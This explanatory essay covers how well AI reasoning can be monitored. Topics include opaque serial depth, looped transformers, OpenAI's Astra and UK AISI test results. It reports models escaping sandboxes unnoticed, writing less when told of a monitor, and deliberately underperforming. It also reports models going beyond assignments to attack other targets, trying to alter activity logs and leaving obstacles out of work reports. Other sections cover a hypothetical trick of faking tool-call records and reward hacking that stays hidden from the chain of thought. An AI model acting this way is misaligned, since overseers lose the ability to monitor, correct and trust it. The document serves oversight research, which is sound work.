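To measure how much a model can work out without writing it down, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrowed circuit depth from the theory of computation. They chose this over counting layers because it isn't clear what counts as a layer, and some kinds do much more than others. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers, and mark every point where something readable comes out, such as a written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through a readable point.

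Operations that can happen at the same time don't make the path longer. Adding up 16,384 numbers one by one takes 16,383 steps, but a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in 14 rounds because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Most of the work in a transformer layer is long sums like this, so making a model wider lengthens the path very little, whereas doubling its layers doubles the path.

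Brown-Cohen and colleagues show the method on a tiny network with one input, two rows of four units and one output. The first row takes two steps, because it multiplies and then applies a simple function. The second row takes four, because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function again. The output takes three steps to multiply and add four numbers, which brings the total depth to 9. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the same method gives depths from 4,490 steps for the smallest model they calculated to 11,662 for the largest.

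These figures are upper limits, because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit that does the same job. The definition also has to limit the size of the circuit. Otherwise a huge circuit could just look up a stored answer for every possible input, and even a model that reasoned silently for hours might count as shallow.

A model's design strongly affects how long a chain of computation it can run without writing anything readable. In an ordinary transformer, this unread path is one forward pass long, but in a model that reasons in activations, it grows with every pass. If the model also has a lasting memory of activations that it can read, work on and write back to, the model's size no longer limits the length of the path.

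### Redwood Research's version

Someone still has to decide which points in the circuit are readable. Redwood Research published a rule for this in September 2026 and a revised paper in November. A model's output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. Developers also must not have added symbols with no human meaning or modified the model to use its words as a code for another kind of data.

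The ban on codes closes a loophole. A developer could translate a model's activations into fluent paragraphs after each pass and translate them back before the next one. The system would appear to reason in text, but the words would only encode the activations.

Under this rule, a model's depth doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow its text. Depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns the model's CoT into gibberish, or if developers train it to do several written steps in one pass. Redwood accepts this because it wants a number that a company can calculate before training a model, when the company can still choose another design. A model with low depth therefore has to put long reasoning through the text, but that text may not make sense.

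For a standard transformer, Redwood gives this estimate:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, the sequence length is how many tokens it is working with, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The formula follows from the sums inside a layer. Three sums run over the hidden size and a fourth runs over a list four times as long, which together take 4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + 2 steps. Another sum runs over about 128 numbers and takes seven steps, and the last runs over all the tokens. Redwood allows eight more steps for everything else, so the constant in the formula is 2 + 7 + 8 = 17.

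An example model has 100 layers and a hidden size of 16,384, and it processes a sequence of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the hidden size and sequence length are 14 and 17, so each layer takes 4 × 14 + 17 + 17 = 90 steps. The table shows what happens if developers change how this model runs.

| How the model runs | Calculation | Unread steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each layer once per token | 100 × 90 | 9,000 |
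| 50 of the layers three times per token, the other 50 once | (50 + 3 × 50) × 90 | 18,000 |
| Unread activations carried through 10,000 passes | 10,000 × 9,000 | 90,000,000 |

Doubling the hidden size would add only four steps per layer, or about 4%, and doubling the length of the text would add about 1%. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any company's secret model had more than twice that. The looped model in the table is slightly above the 17,000 figure, and the model that carries its activations forward is more than 5,000 times deeper than any open model.

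Researchers have already built a small model of this last kind. Raschka describes an August 2026 paper on a "full-bandwidth transformer", which combines each new token with the final activations from the previous pass and feeds both into the next one. The model still writes text, but it also carries forward activations that nobody reads, so the chain of unread computation gets longer with every token. A version with about a billion parameters solved maths problems at least as accurately as before with less written reasoning, but this reduction disappeared after developers trained it to follow instructions.

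Redwood's count is misleading for some models. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because that model contains long chains of trivial calculations, and Redwood calls this a flaw in the definition. It also classes Google's DiffusionGemma as deep, although Engels and his colleagues found that model about as easy to monitor as the ordinary model it is based on. Depth measures how much unread reasoning a design permits, and a model may use only a small part of that.

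The two groups' figures shouldn't be compared with each other either, because their methods allow different basic operations. For a 28-layer test model with a hidden size of 2,048 and a sequence of 512 tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives 4,096 steps, while Redwood's formula gives 28 × 70, or 1,960. The calculator overestimates by about 28%, and the test model isn't quite standard, but these don't explain the whole gap. If a company reported a depth of 15,000 without naming its method, outsiders would learn very little.

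### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer repeats some of its layers, which adds depth without adding weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Huginn, the research model that the press compared with Astra, has two opening layers, four middle layers that can repeat, and two closing layers. On every loop, the middle layers receive their own previous output and the output of the opening layers, so information about the question isn't lost. Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops, or have it stop once another loop barely changes its prediction for the next token.

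Repeating layers helps with some tasks more than others. According to Raschka, Huginn stopped improving after about eight loops on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but it kept improving with more loops on grade-school maths and programming. He also describes a 2025 study in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step maths problems. This is awkward for safety because looping seems to help most with the step-by-step work that a complicated plan needs, and overseers count on seeing that work in the text.

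Developers may not want to loop much further. Huginn could use 64 loops, but Ouro uses four and Loopie two. The small model Nanbeige also uses two. Its developers found that more loops brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

Falling loop counts look reassuring, but they exaggerate how much depth has fallen, because later models repeat much larger stacks of layers.

| Model | Layers in the repeated stack | Loops | Layers applied per token |
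| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Huginn, average in training | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn, upper setting | 4 | 64 | 260 |

Ouro passes through more layers in its four loops than Huginn does in its usual 32 loops, and twice as many as GPT-3 had. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model uses only a few loops even if the model is very deep.

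Instability seems to be one obstacle to using more loops. An AI-written survey in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes an experiment on models with 318 million parameters. Ordinary looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, but a modified version trained successfully with up to 12. So instability may be partly an engineering problem, and researchers are working on it. The best evidence against very deep looping is still the computation it requires, and that evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

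### What is known about Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported on 1 September 2026 that a technique that had improved Astra's performance would also lead the model to reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, and OpenAI was reportedly limiting its use to keep the chain of thought readable. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied that Astra was moving to neuralese.

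Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote that he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He was more worried that if OpenAI took the technique further, it could massively increase the recurrence and destroy CoT monitoring altogether.

A few hours after the article appeared, Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation graph, a map of which calculations feed into which others, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That measure is close to opaque serial depth, though he didn't explain how he had calculated it. Korbak and two other researchers, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll, soon made similar statements.

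Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates the claim with made-up numbers, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra applied 180, then at 90 steps per layer GPT-4 would have 10,800 steps and Astra would have 16,200, still below Redwood's ceiling for open models. At exactly twice GPT-4's depth, Astra would have 21,600 steps, somewhat above that ceiling.

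Comparing Astra with GPT-4 may understate how much depth has increased. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced, even though Pachocki's statement is true. Redwood offers this as a possibility, not an estimate.

OpenAI has publicly committed itself to that comparison with GPT-4, but it is less clear whether the company has confirmed the looping. Raschka wrote in September that there was no official confirmation and that Pachocki's words would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers, although he thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped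 design to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm some looping, but it is Kahn's paraphrase, and Pachocki doesn't mention loops in any of the words Kahn quotes.

In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* stated as fact that OpenAI had changed its architecture in a way that lets models think for longer before each token of the CoT. The article is about OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the start of that month. The three had warned that OpenAI's models might be gaining a new way to hide their reasoning. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, and they dispute its account. Their warning shows that two of the people who had backed Pachocki's reassurance in September were themselves worried about where OpenAI was heading, though the dispute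 is not evidence about Astra's depth.

Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture later. In November, Redwood was still relying on press reports and his September statement. OpenAI has been more forthcoming about how its models behave. In documentation for Astra's successor, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that the newer model is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

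Greenblatt, who has since moved from Redwood to METR, had asked about more than Astra's current depth. He wanted to know whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops, perhaps after a little extra training, whether Astra's ability to reason without writing it down was a jump above the earlier trend, and whether the new design would make it natural to increase depth massively in a future model. He added that the news would be much less concerning if Astra used only a few loops and gained little from more.

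Pachocki's figure doesn't answer any of these questions. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming that a single pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. That is a reasonable guess about the present setting, but it can't show how far OpenAI could increase the number of loops.

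### How low a limit would have to be

Suppose OpenAI published an exact depth for Astra. We would still need to know how much planning fits into that many steps.

Theory gives some support to the idea that depth limits planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. They point to planning problems that require choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's size can't solve these problems in general.

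Geoffrey Irving draws on the same theory when he objects that only a very low cap helps and that one in the hundreds is "a fake bound". He imagines a company announcing that its looped model is safe because it still occasionally emits an English token, with only a low-depth circuit in between. He compares this to a company that says it monitors the CoT without giving its error rates. What matters is the circuit's depth in the first case and the monitor's error rates in the second.

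The theory and the objection are compatible. Theorems of this kind describe how the required depth grows as problems get larger, but they don't say whether 9,000 steps are enough for a plan with 30 moves. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithm is 17, so the ordinary model in the first table already has more than 500 times that many steps. (Irving was probably thinking of hundreds of layers, since any current model has far more than a few hundred steps.)

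Fabien Roger's threshold of 100,000 operations can't be compared directly with Redwood's ceiling of 17,000, because the two use different units. Roger counts 400 operations per pass for GPT-3, which had 96 layers, or roughly four per layer. Redwood's formula gives about 90 per layer for a large model. At that rate, Roger's threshold of 250 passes is about 2.2 million of Redwood's steps. A model with a depth of 90,000 by Redwood's measure would therefore have used only about a twenty-fourth of Roger's limit, although comparing the raw numbers would put it close to that limit.

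Even in the right units, Roger's line is meant to mark only where a model stops relying mainly on text. A model may become able to deceive its overseers much earlier.

Redwood Research argues that the worst acts should still need written reasoning, because a model can consider many strategies in parallel but at some point has to pick one, find its problems and revise it.

The Hugging Face attack weakened that argument for at least one researcher. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a rogue model needs to work out only one trick without writing it down, not its whole plan. The trick just has to get it more room to think, such as by faking the records of its tool calls. The model could then reason inside the hidden calls, much as some models already reason in code comments when they have no CoT. According to the essay, twice GPT-4's depth probably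 isn't enough to devise a robust version of this trick, but 10 or 20 times might be.

Those multiples are guesses, but they show why the two sides can agree on Astra's depth and disagree about the danger. A model that applies 200 layers' worth of thought has a wide margin if the shortest dangerous plan needs 1,000, but if the plan needs only 250, another modest increase in depth would use up the margin.

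### Testing models that may not write

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. Unlike depth, which measures what the design permits, the time horizon measures what the model can do, so it can reflect improvements that don't change the number of layers.

The horizon seems to rise steeply with depth. A 2026 paper about these horizons found that multiplying a model's layers by 1.3 doubles its horizon, according to a researcher who worked on it and also wrote the essay on Astra's architecture. The researcher warns that the experiments, which used models with public weights, had several confounders, and that the team isn't very confident in the exact number. Extra loops would presumably help less than extra layers, because they reuse the same weights.

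Taken at face value, the rule makes Pachocki's factor of two less comforting. If the horizon doubles each time the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. If Astra were three times as deep as its predecessors, the rule would predict a horizon about 18 times as long.

In September 2026, an independent tester tried to measure Astra's ability to calculate without writing out its reasoning directly. The tester gave models long lists of small calculations, each of which changed one of four variables using the current values of the others. The models had to reply with a single number at the end, and the tester checked that they had produced no hidden reasoning text. The list length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about seven times GPT-4's and about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model.

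The prediction of six is close to the result of seven, but for several reasons this can't support the conclusion that Astra is about twice as deep as GPT-4.

The two numbers measure different things, because the rule is about human working time on a range of tasks, while the test used strings of artificial calculations. If a model needs a fixed number of layers for each line of the list, doubling its layers should only double the number of lines it can handle, so the factor of seven is far more than doubling the layers would explain.

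On some long but simple lists, Astra could also apparently predict the result statistically without doing every step. When the tester switched to operations that make such shortcuts harder, all the models did worse, and Astra's lead over the others fell to about threefold. Astra was still the clear outlier, so shortcuts probably don't explain its whole lead.

GPT-4 and Astra differ in more than depth. In the original results, Sol's horizon was already about 1.75 times GPT-4's, and in OpenAI's study of base models, described earlier, models that predicted text better also tended to be better at unwritten reasoning. A larger or better-trained model may do more in each layer, or it may have practised on more problems like these. Pachocki's "within a factor of two" would also be true if Astra were only slightly deeper than GPT-4, so it doesn't establish that Astra is twice as deep.

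The tester's results suggest an answer to one of Greenblatt's questions. Astra's unwritten reasoning looks well above the earlier trend, at least on this kind of task. To find the cause, someone would have to run the same model with different numbers of loops and compare the horizons, and only OpenAI can do that with Astra.

A longer horizon doesn't necessarily make a model much better at evading monitors either. Joey Yudelson, who commented on a draft of the essay, made a rough estimate using SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which models attempt sabotage while a monitor watches. He estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade the monitor. Under the 1.3 rule, that many layers would lengthen the horizon by a factor of roughly 110 to 240. If both estimates were right, even a sevenfold jump would bring only a modest gain in evasion. But Yudelson's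 estimate is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the researchers behind the 1.3 rule distrust it themselves.

Developers can't simply replace depth with these tests. Redwood Research points out that a model may perform below its ability when told to answer at once, and that a scheming model might fail deliberately. Extra training on the test tasks would bring out more of the model's ability, but it could also teach it new skills. A company can also run the tests only after paying to train the model.

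### Whether stored activations could get round the limit

All the reassuring calculations about looped models assume that the count restarts with each new token, but the way a model stores its earlier work could undermine that assumption.

An ordinary transformer caches activations from earlier tokens separately for each layer, so a result from a later layer can get back to the first layer only through the written token. The same limit applies to a looped model that also caches each loop separately, because the first loop on a new token can use only the first loop's activations from earlier tokens.

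Keeping all those entries takes a lot of memory, so a developer might make the loops share storage. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five sets of entries. The sixth loop then overwrites what the first loop stored. When the first loop runs on the next token, it reads the sixth loop's activations from the previous token instead of its own. Results from later loops can therefore feed into the first loop of the next token without being written as text.

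At the next token, the model can work on these results for five more loops and pass them on in the same way. Each token adds about five loops to the unread path, so after 1,000 tokens the path would be about 5,000 loops long, even though the model never ran more than ten loops on any one token. The model would still have to write tokens to keep going, but they could be harmless filler.

Huginn's developers describe such a sharing scheme and note that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops suggests. Raschka reports that the Nanbeige team tried sharing one cache between the model's two runs. This halved the cache's memory use but made the model worse, and the team released the version with separate caches. Developers short of memory might still accept a worse model, or find a way of sharing that does less harm.

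There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way. The independent tester designed the lists of calculations so that a model with a shared cache could in principle work through them as it read. A shared cache would explain Astra's high score, but better training and extra layers would explain it just as well.

Pachocki's statement would rule out this kind of sharing only if he measured the longest unread path across a whole response, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Redwood both do, rather than just the work done for one token. OpenAI could say which he meant without revealing how Astra works.

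## Whether readability is already declining, and why

Few people know how deep Astra's computation is, but outsiders have been able to test what the model does. UK AISI examines leading models before release, and on 2 December 2026 it published evidence on how easy they are to monitor. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

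The speed matters because much of the case that the loss could be managed assumes a gradual decline that developers can see.

### What AISI's tests found

AISI gave models competition maths problems and did not let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account, Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before solved problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. This nearly sevenfold increase is about what the rule of thumb from the previous section predicts for a model with twice as many layers, though better training could also explain it.

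This weakens the argument that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve difficult problems. A problem that earlier models would have had to work through in writing may now leave a monitor nothing to read. Planning an escape is a different task from solving a maths problem, so the result doesn't show how much of an escape Astra could plan without writing out its reasoning.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their chain of thought (CoT). Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. AISI gave the models explicit instructions in all these cases, and it gives no figures for how often models do the same in ordinary use.

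In another experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach and do. A monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the most weakly defended sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs. The newest model AISI tested, which it calls DERWENT without naming the developer, did so in 32%.

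The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. Mythos escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. If earlier models refused less often, excluding refusals could explain part of the rise. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

This experiment suggests that monitoring actions has become less reliable, which makes the reasoning text more valuable as long as it stays informative. It doesn't show that the text has become less useful, because the monitor never saw it.

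Some models also behave differently when they think someone is watching. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This is partly reassuring because the overseers learned of the suspicion by reading the models' reasoning. A model that suspected a test without mentioning it would be a bigger problem, and the blogger Zvi writes that Astra was already doing this.

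Google DeepMind acknowledges that Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, as 凤凰网 also reports. The decline is therefore not confined to OpenAI.

### What AISI had predicted

AISI had expected something like this. For its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and his co-authors interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the research on five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its CoT, its activations, its memory, and what it discloses after honesty training. For each source, they asked which property of current models made it useful and how that property might disappear. They rated these pathways by how likely each was to do serious damage before AI systems fully automate AI research, with "likely" meaning a 55% to 75% chance.

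In May, UK AISI still thought that existing techniques largely worked well, but it warned that they relied on features that future models might not share, including reasoning in text and a limited ability to game tests. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would take over, and about whether watching and restricting a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. UK AISI added that "some loss of oversight could go unnoticed" because developers didn't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

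The December results partly support the forecast, and they also mean that some of the loss has been noticed. AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

### Control over the written reasoning

As described earlier, researchers at OpenAI and three universities found that models could hardly change their written reasoning on request. Early in 2026, this was one of the best reasons for confidence in CoT monitoring. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the model had to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Other instructions were to write in a different style or use particular phrases, as Shivam reports. The score is the share of CoTs that followed the instruction.

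For instance, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. Models followed such instructions far more often in their final answers than in their reasoning, scoring 37.8% to 69.3% in the answers. Press accounts differ on the highest score for reasoning. Shivam gives 15.4%, while The Decoder reports 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and says most models stayed below 10%.

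Some findings suggested that this poor control would last. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut the scores by more than a factor of ten, and longer reasoning and harder tasks also lowered them. Developers were doing more reinforcement learning and setting harder tasks. Telling a model about the monitor raised its score by at most four percentage points.

It improved anyway. The Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports newer scores from the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with Astra. The table lists them beside the older scores from The Decoder.

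| Model | Length of reasoning | Share of CoTs that followed the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

Only the last three rows are directly comparable, because longer reasoning lowers the score and 10,000 characters is roughly 2,500 tokens of English. The score rises very steeply across those rows. Astra follows instructions about its reasoning roughly as often as the models in the earlier study followed them in their final answers. A developer watching this measure would have had one warning, Sol's score, before the score nearly quadrupled.

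It isn't clear why control improved so much. In the March study, larger open models had more control than smaller ones. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle, described in the first section, found that reinforcement learning can increase control, which seems to contradict the finding that it lowers control scores. The effect may depend on what developers reward. Training on maths gives a model no practice at following instructions about style, but training it to follow detailed instructions might also help it control its CoT.

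A high score also doesn't mean that a model can hide a plan. Leaving out a word is much easier than leaving out a plan while using the text to develop it. A model that can control a short text may also fail to control a long one. If Astra's 60.9% applied independently to every stretch of 1,000 tokens, Astra would follow the instruction through 10,000 tokens only 0.7% of the time (0.609 to the tenth power). Real failures aren't independent, since a model that succeeds in the first stretch will probably do better than average in the next, but AISI also found that models struggle over long texts.

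The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that the decline will stay gradual. If a later model succeeded on 95% of the short stretches, it would succeed over 10,000 tokens about 60% of the time. Raising the success rate on short texts by about half would therefore take a model from almost always failing on long ones to succeeding more often than not.

### Astra's other results

OpenAI also ran tests in which it told Astra that a monitor was reading its CoT, and the model sometimes wrote far less. According to Financial Express, some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. Monitorability fell further when OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitor. In some cases, Astra deliberately underperformed. In others, it reasoned about how its overseers were assessing it, then acted in ways that could undermine the assessment.

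Yet by other measures Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, it set off about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes this as a seesaw, in which models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

If the warnings came partly from reading the CoT, the two trends are hard to separate. Suppose the older model makes 100 bad attempts and the monitor misses 20% of them, so it flags 80. The newer model sets off only 40 warnings, but the monitor now misses 40% of its attempts, so it must have made about 67. Warnings have halved, but attempts have fallen by only a third, and missed attempts have risen from 20 to 27. These miss rates are invented, but the example shows why a developer can't assume that bad attempts have fallen as much as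 warnings once monitorability has changed.

The best evidence against a severe decline comes from cases in which Astra misbehaved and its reasoning showed it. AISI ran simulations in which Astra could go beyond its assignment and attack other targets through the software they relied on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set. Astra often noted in its reasoning what the assignment covered and then went beyond it anyway, so a monitor reading that text would have had ample evidence of the misbehavior. Astra went beyond the assignment much less when told that anything not listed was out of bounds.

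OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. According to 凤凰网, their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with it. So Astra can write less when it knows about a monitor and can leave things out when instructed, but it still seems to write down much of its misbehaviour without such instructions.

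Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's system card, which Zvi quotes, adds that the two models perform similarly on most alignment tests, but Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi expects that chain-of-thought monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, though he accepts that a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

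### Training that teaches models to leave things out

These results show a decline but not its cause. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, a Romanian press account, reports that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company did not aim for this. Pachocki says the trend has causes besides architecture, which is plausible because experiments on other models have found several such causes.

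In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training can make a model's chain of thought (CoT) less informative. A monitor that read the CoT could catch the model cheating on coding tasks, so they used the monitor in training to penalise the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Light pressure helped, but under heavier pressure the model kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped writing that it meant to.

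*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites several later studies that also found models obscuring their reasoning under pressure from a monitor. Drori and colleagues found in 2025 that the obvious remedy, grading only the final answer and not the chain of thought, doesn't fully solve the problem.

Their explanation has two parts. First, reasoning and answers share the same weights, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start writing harmless-looking reasoning too. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to answers that the grader scores highly, training strengthens that reasoning too, even though the grader never sees it. Hadida and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model that has learned to obscure its reasoning this way can keep doing so on tasks it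 wasn't trained on.

Drori's result makes the effect much harder to avoid, because developers can't train a useful model without judging its answers. The size of the effect probably depends on how they judge them. A grader that checks for signs of bad intent pushes a model to sound innocent much more strongly than one that checks whether a sum is right.

### Rewards that miss their target

Yan and Hewitt removed the monitor from training and studied what happens when a developer rewards the wrong thing. Developers do this by accident whenever an automatic check fails to measure what they want, for example when software tests miss a bug.

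Yan and Hewitt used three open models and three tasks. For each combination, they trained one copy with a correct reward and another with a deliberately faulty one. A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Luna then read the question and the CoT, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. The table's monitoring score is a version of the g-mean² described earlier, where 1 is perfect. The figures are averages across the three models.

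| What the prompt asked for | What the faulty reward favoured | Answers that exploited the reward | Monitoring score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Fair scores for two chatbots' answers | A higher score for Gemini than for Claude | 98% | 0.02 |
| Code that passes every test | Code that passes some tests and fails others | 62% | 0.16 |

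Overall, the monitor flagged 18% of the answers that exploited the reward. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. A better monitor didn't help much, as we would expect if the text contained no sign of what the model was about to do. Luna's average score was only 0.09 higher than that of the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

The training method may explain how this happens without the model trying to hide anything. It samples eight attempts at each question, compares each attempt's reward with the average, and makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose two of the eight answers run over the word limit and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn nothing. The average is 0.25, so the two long answers score 0.75 above it. Training then reinforces everything in those two attempts, including any reasoning that reminded the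 model to stay within the limit. After many rounds, the model has learned to write the reminder and then exceed the limit.

Taylor wrote in May that overseers could usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad, but found it much harder when the model was unaware of the fault. A model may well be unaware of a habit it acquired from a faulty reward.

The study's title slightly overstates its results. The monitoring scores mostly stayed low throughout training, so the experiment shows that models can learn to cheat without revealing it, but not that their reasoning used to expose the cheating and then stopped. The tasks also demand little planning. A model can write too much, or prefer Gemini, without working anything out first, and anyone who counted the words in the answers would have caught every violation of the limit. We can therefore learn more from Yan and Hewitt about bad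 habits than about cheating that requires long planning.

They also tested whether the contradiction between the prompt and the reward was the cause, by removing the word limit from the prompt. The average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. One model became easier to monitor because its reasoning listed many topics to cover, so the monitor could predict a long answer.

That kind of list can influence a model even if a monitor doesn't recognise it. When Yan and Hewitt gave chains of thought from the word-limit task to an untrained model, lists of topics led it to exceed the limit about as often as reasoning that openly stated the faulty aim.

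### A partial remedy

Without using any knowledge of the fault, Yan and Hewitt then tried to get the models to reveal what they had learned to do. After a first round of training, they showed another language model some of the answers and their rewards, and asked what the reward seemed to favour. It proposed eight descriptions. They kept the one that most increased an untrained model's reward when they added it to the prompt.

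They then restarted training from the original model. They included the description in the prompt for half of the attempts at each question and trained the model to produce the same kind of reasoning when the description was missing. Afterwards, the CoTs contained sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor caught 85% of the answers that exploited the reward, up from 18%, and the average monitoring score rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

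The models still exploited the reward in 79% of cases, down from 87%, so the method mostly makes cheating visible instead of stopping it. It also requires a second training run and raised more false alarms, particularly for correctly trained models in the task of comparing chatbots. But a developer who reads that a reward favours Gemini "regardless of response quality" can repair the reward, and this may be the method's more valuable use.

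Another problem with the remedy is that it works by shaping what the model writes in its reasoning, and the research on monitor pressure gives developers good reason to be careful about doing that. Training a model to report a known fault also might not make it more likely to report others.

### Reasoning that becomes unreadable or disappears

Reinforcement learning can also make the reasoning text itself harder to read, as with the odd wording of OpenAI's o3 and the mixed languages in an early version of DeepSeek R1.

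Yan and Hewitt saw a more extreme change in their coding task. In some runs, the reasoning of the two gpt-oss models shrank to phrases such as "Output code". In others, the same models trained with the same faulty reward kept writing long CoTs that included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for mistakes. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions. For the smaller model, the monitoring score averaged 0.27 across three runs, with a spread of 0.27. If a developer trains a large model only once, whether its reasoning stays readable may therefore depend partly on luck.

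Illegible text is probably the least important cause of the decline in leading models so far. The largest changes that AISI and OpenAI report are in how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it controls what it writes. Gibberish is also easier to notice than a fluent CoT with something missing. Illegible text could matter more later if models develop concepts that people don't share, but the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how much this would happen.

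OpenAI's lifecycle study suggests that models that predict text more accurately also reason better without writing out their steps, a cause of declining readability that affects every developer. AISI's maths result fits this pattern, although recurrent depth may have contributed to Astra's jump. More capable models may also be better at working out that someone is reading their CoT, which could lead them to write less.

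### Which causes developers can reverse

Direct pressure on the CoT is the easiest cause to remove, since a developer can stop applying it. Developers have to check the training system regularly for accidental pressure, and a model that has already learned to obscure its reasoning may need retraining from an earlier version. Developers can also refuse some technical changes. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a new method that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

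Developers have less control over the effects of grading answers and of faulty rewards. They can keep graders that look for bad intent away from the parts of the model's output where such grading does the most harm, and they can fix the faults they find. But Yan and Hewitt think perfect checks are infeasible for complex tasks, which developers increasingly use to train their agents. Unwritten reasoning also grows with general ability, and a developer could reverse that growth only by settling for a weaker model.

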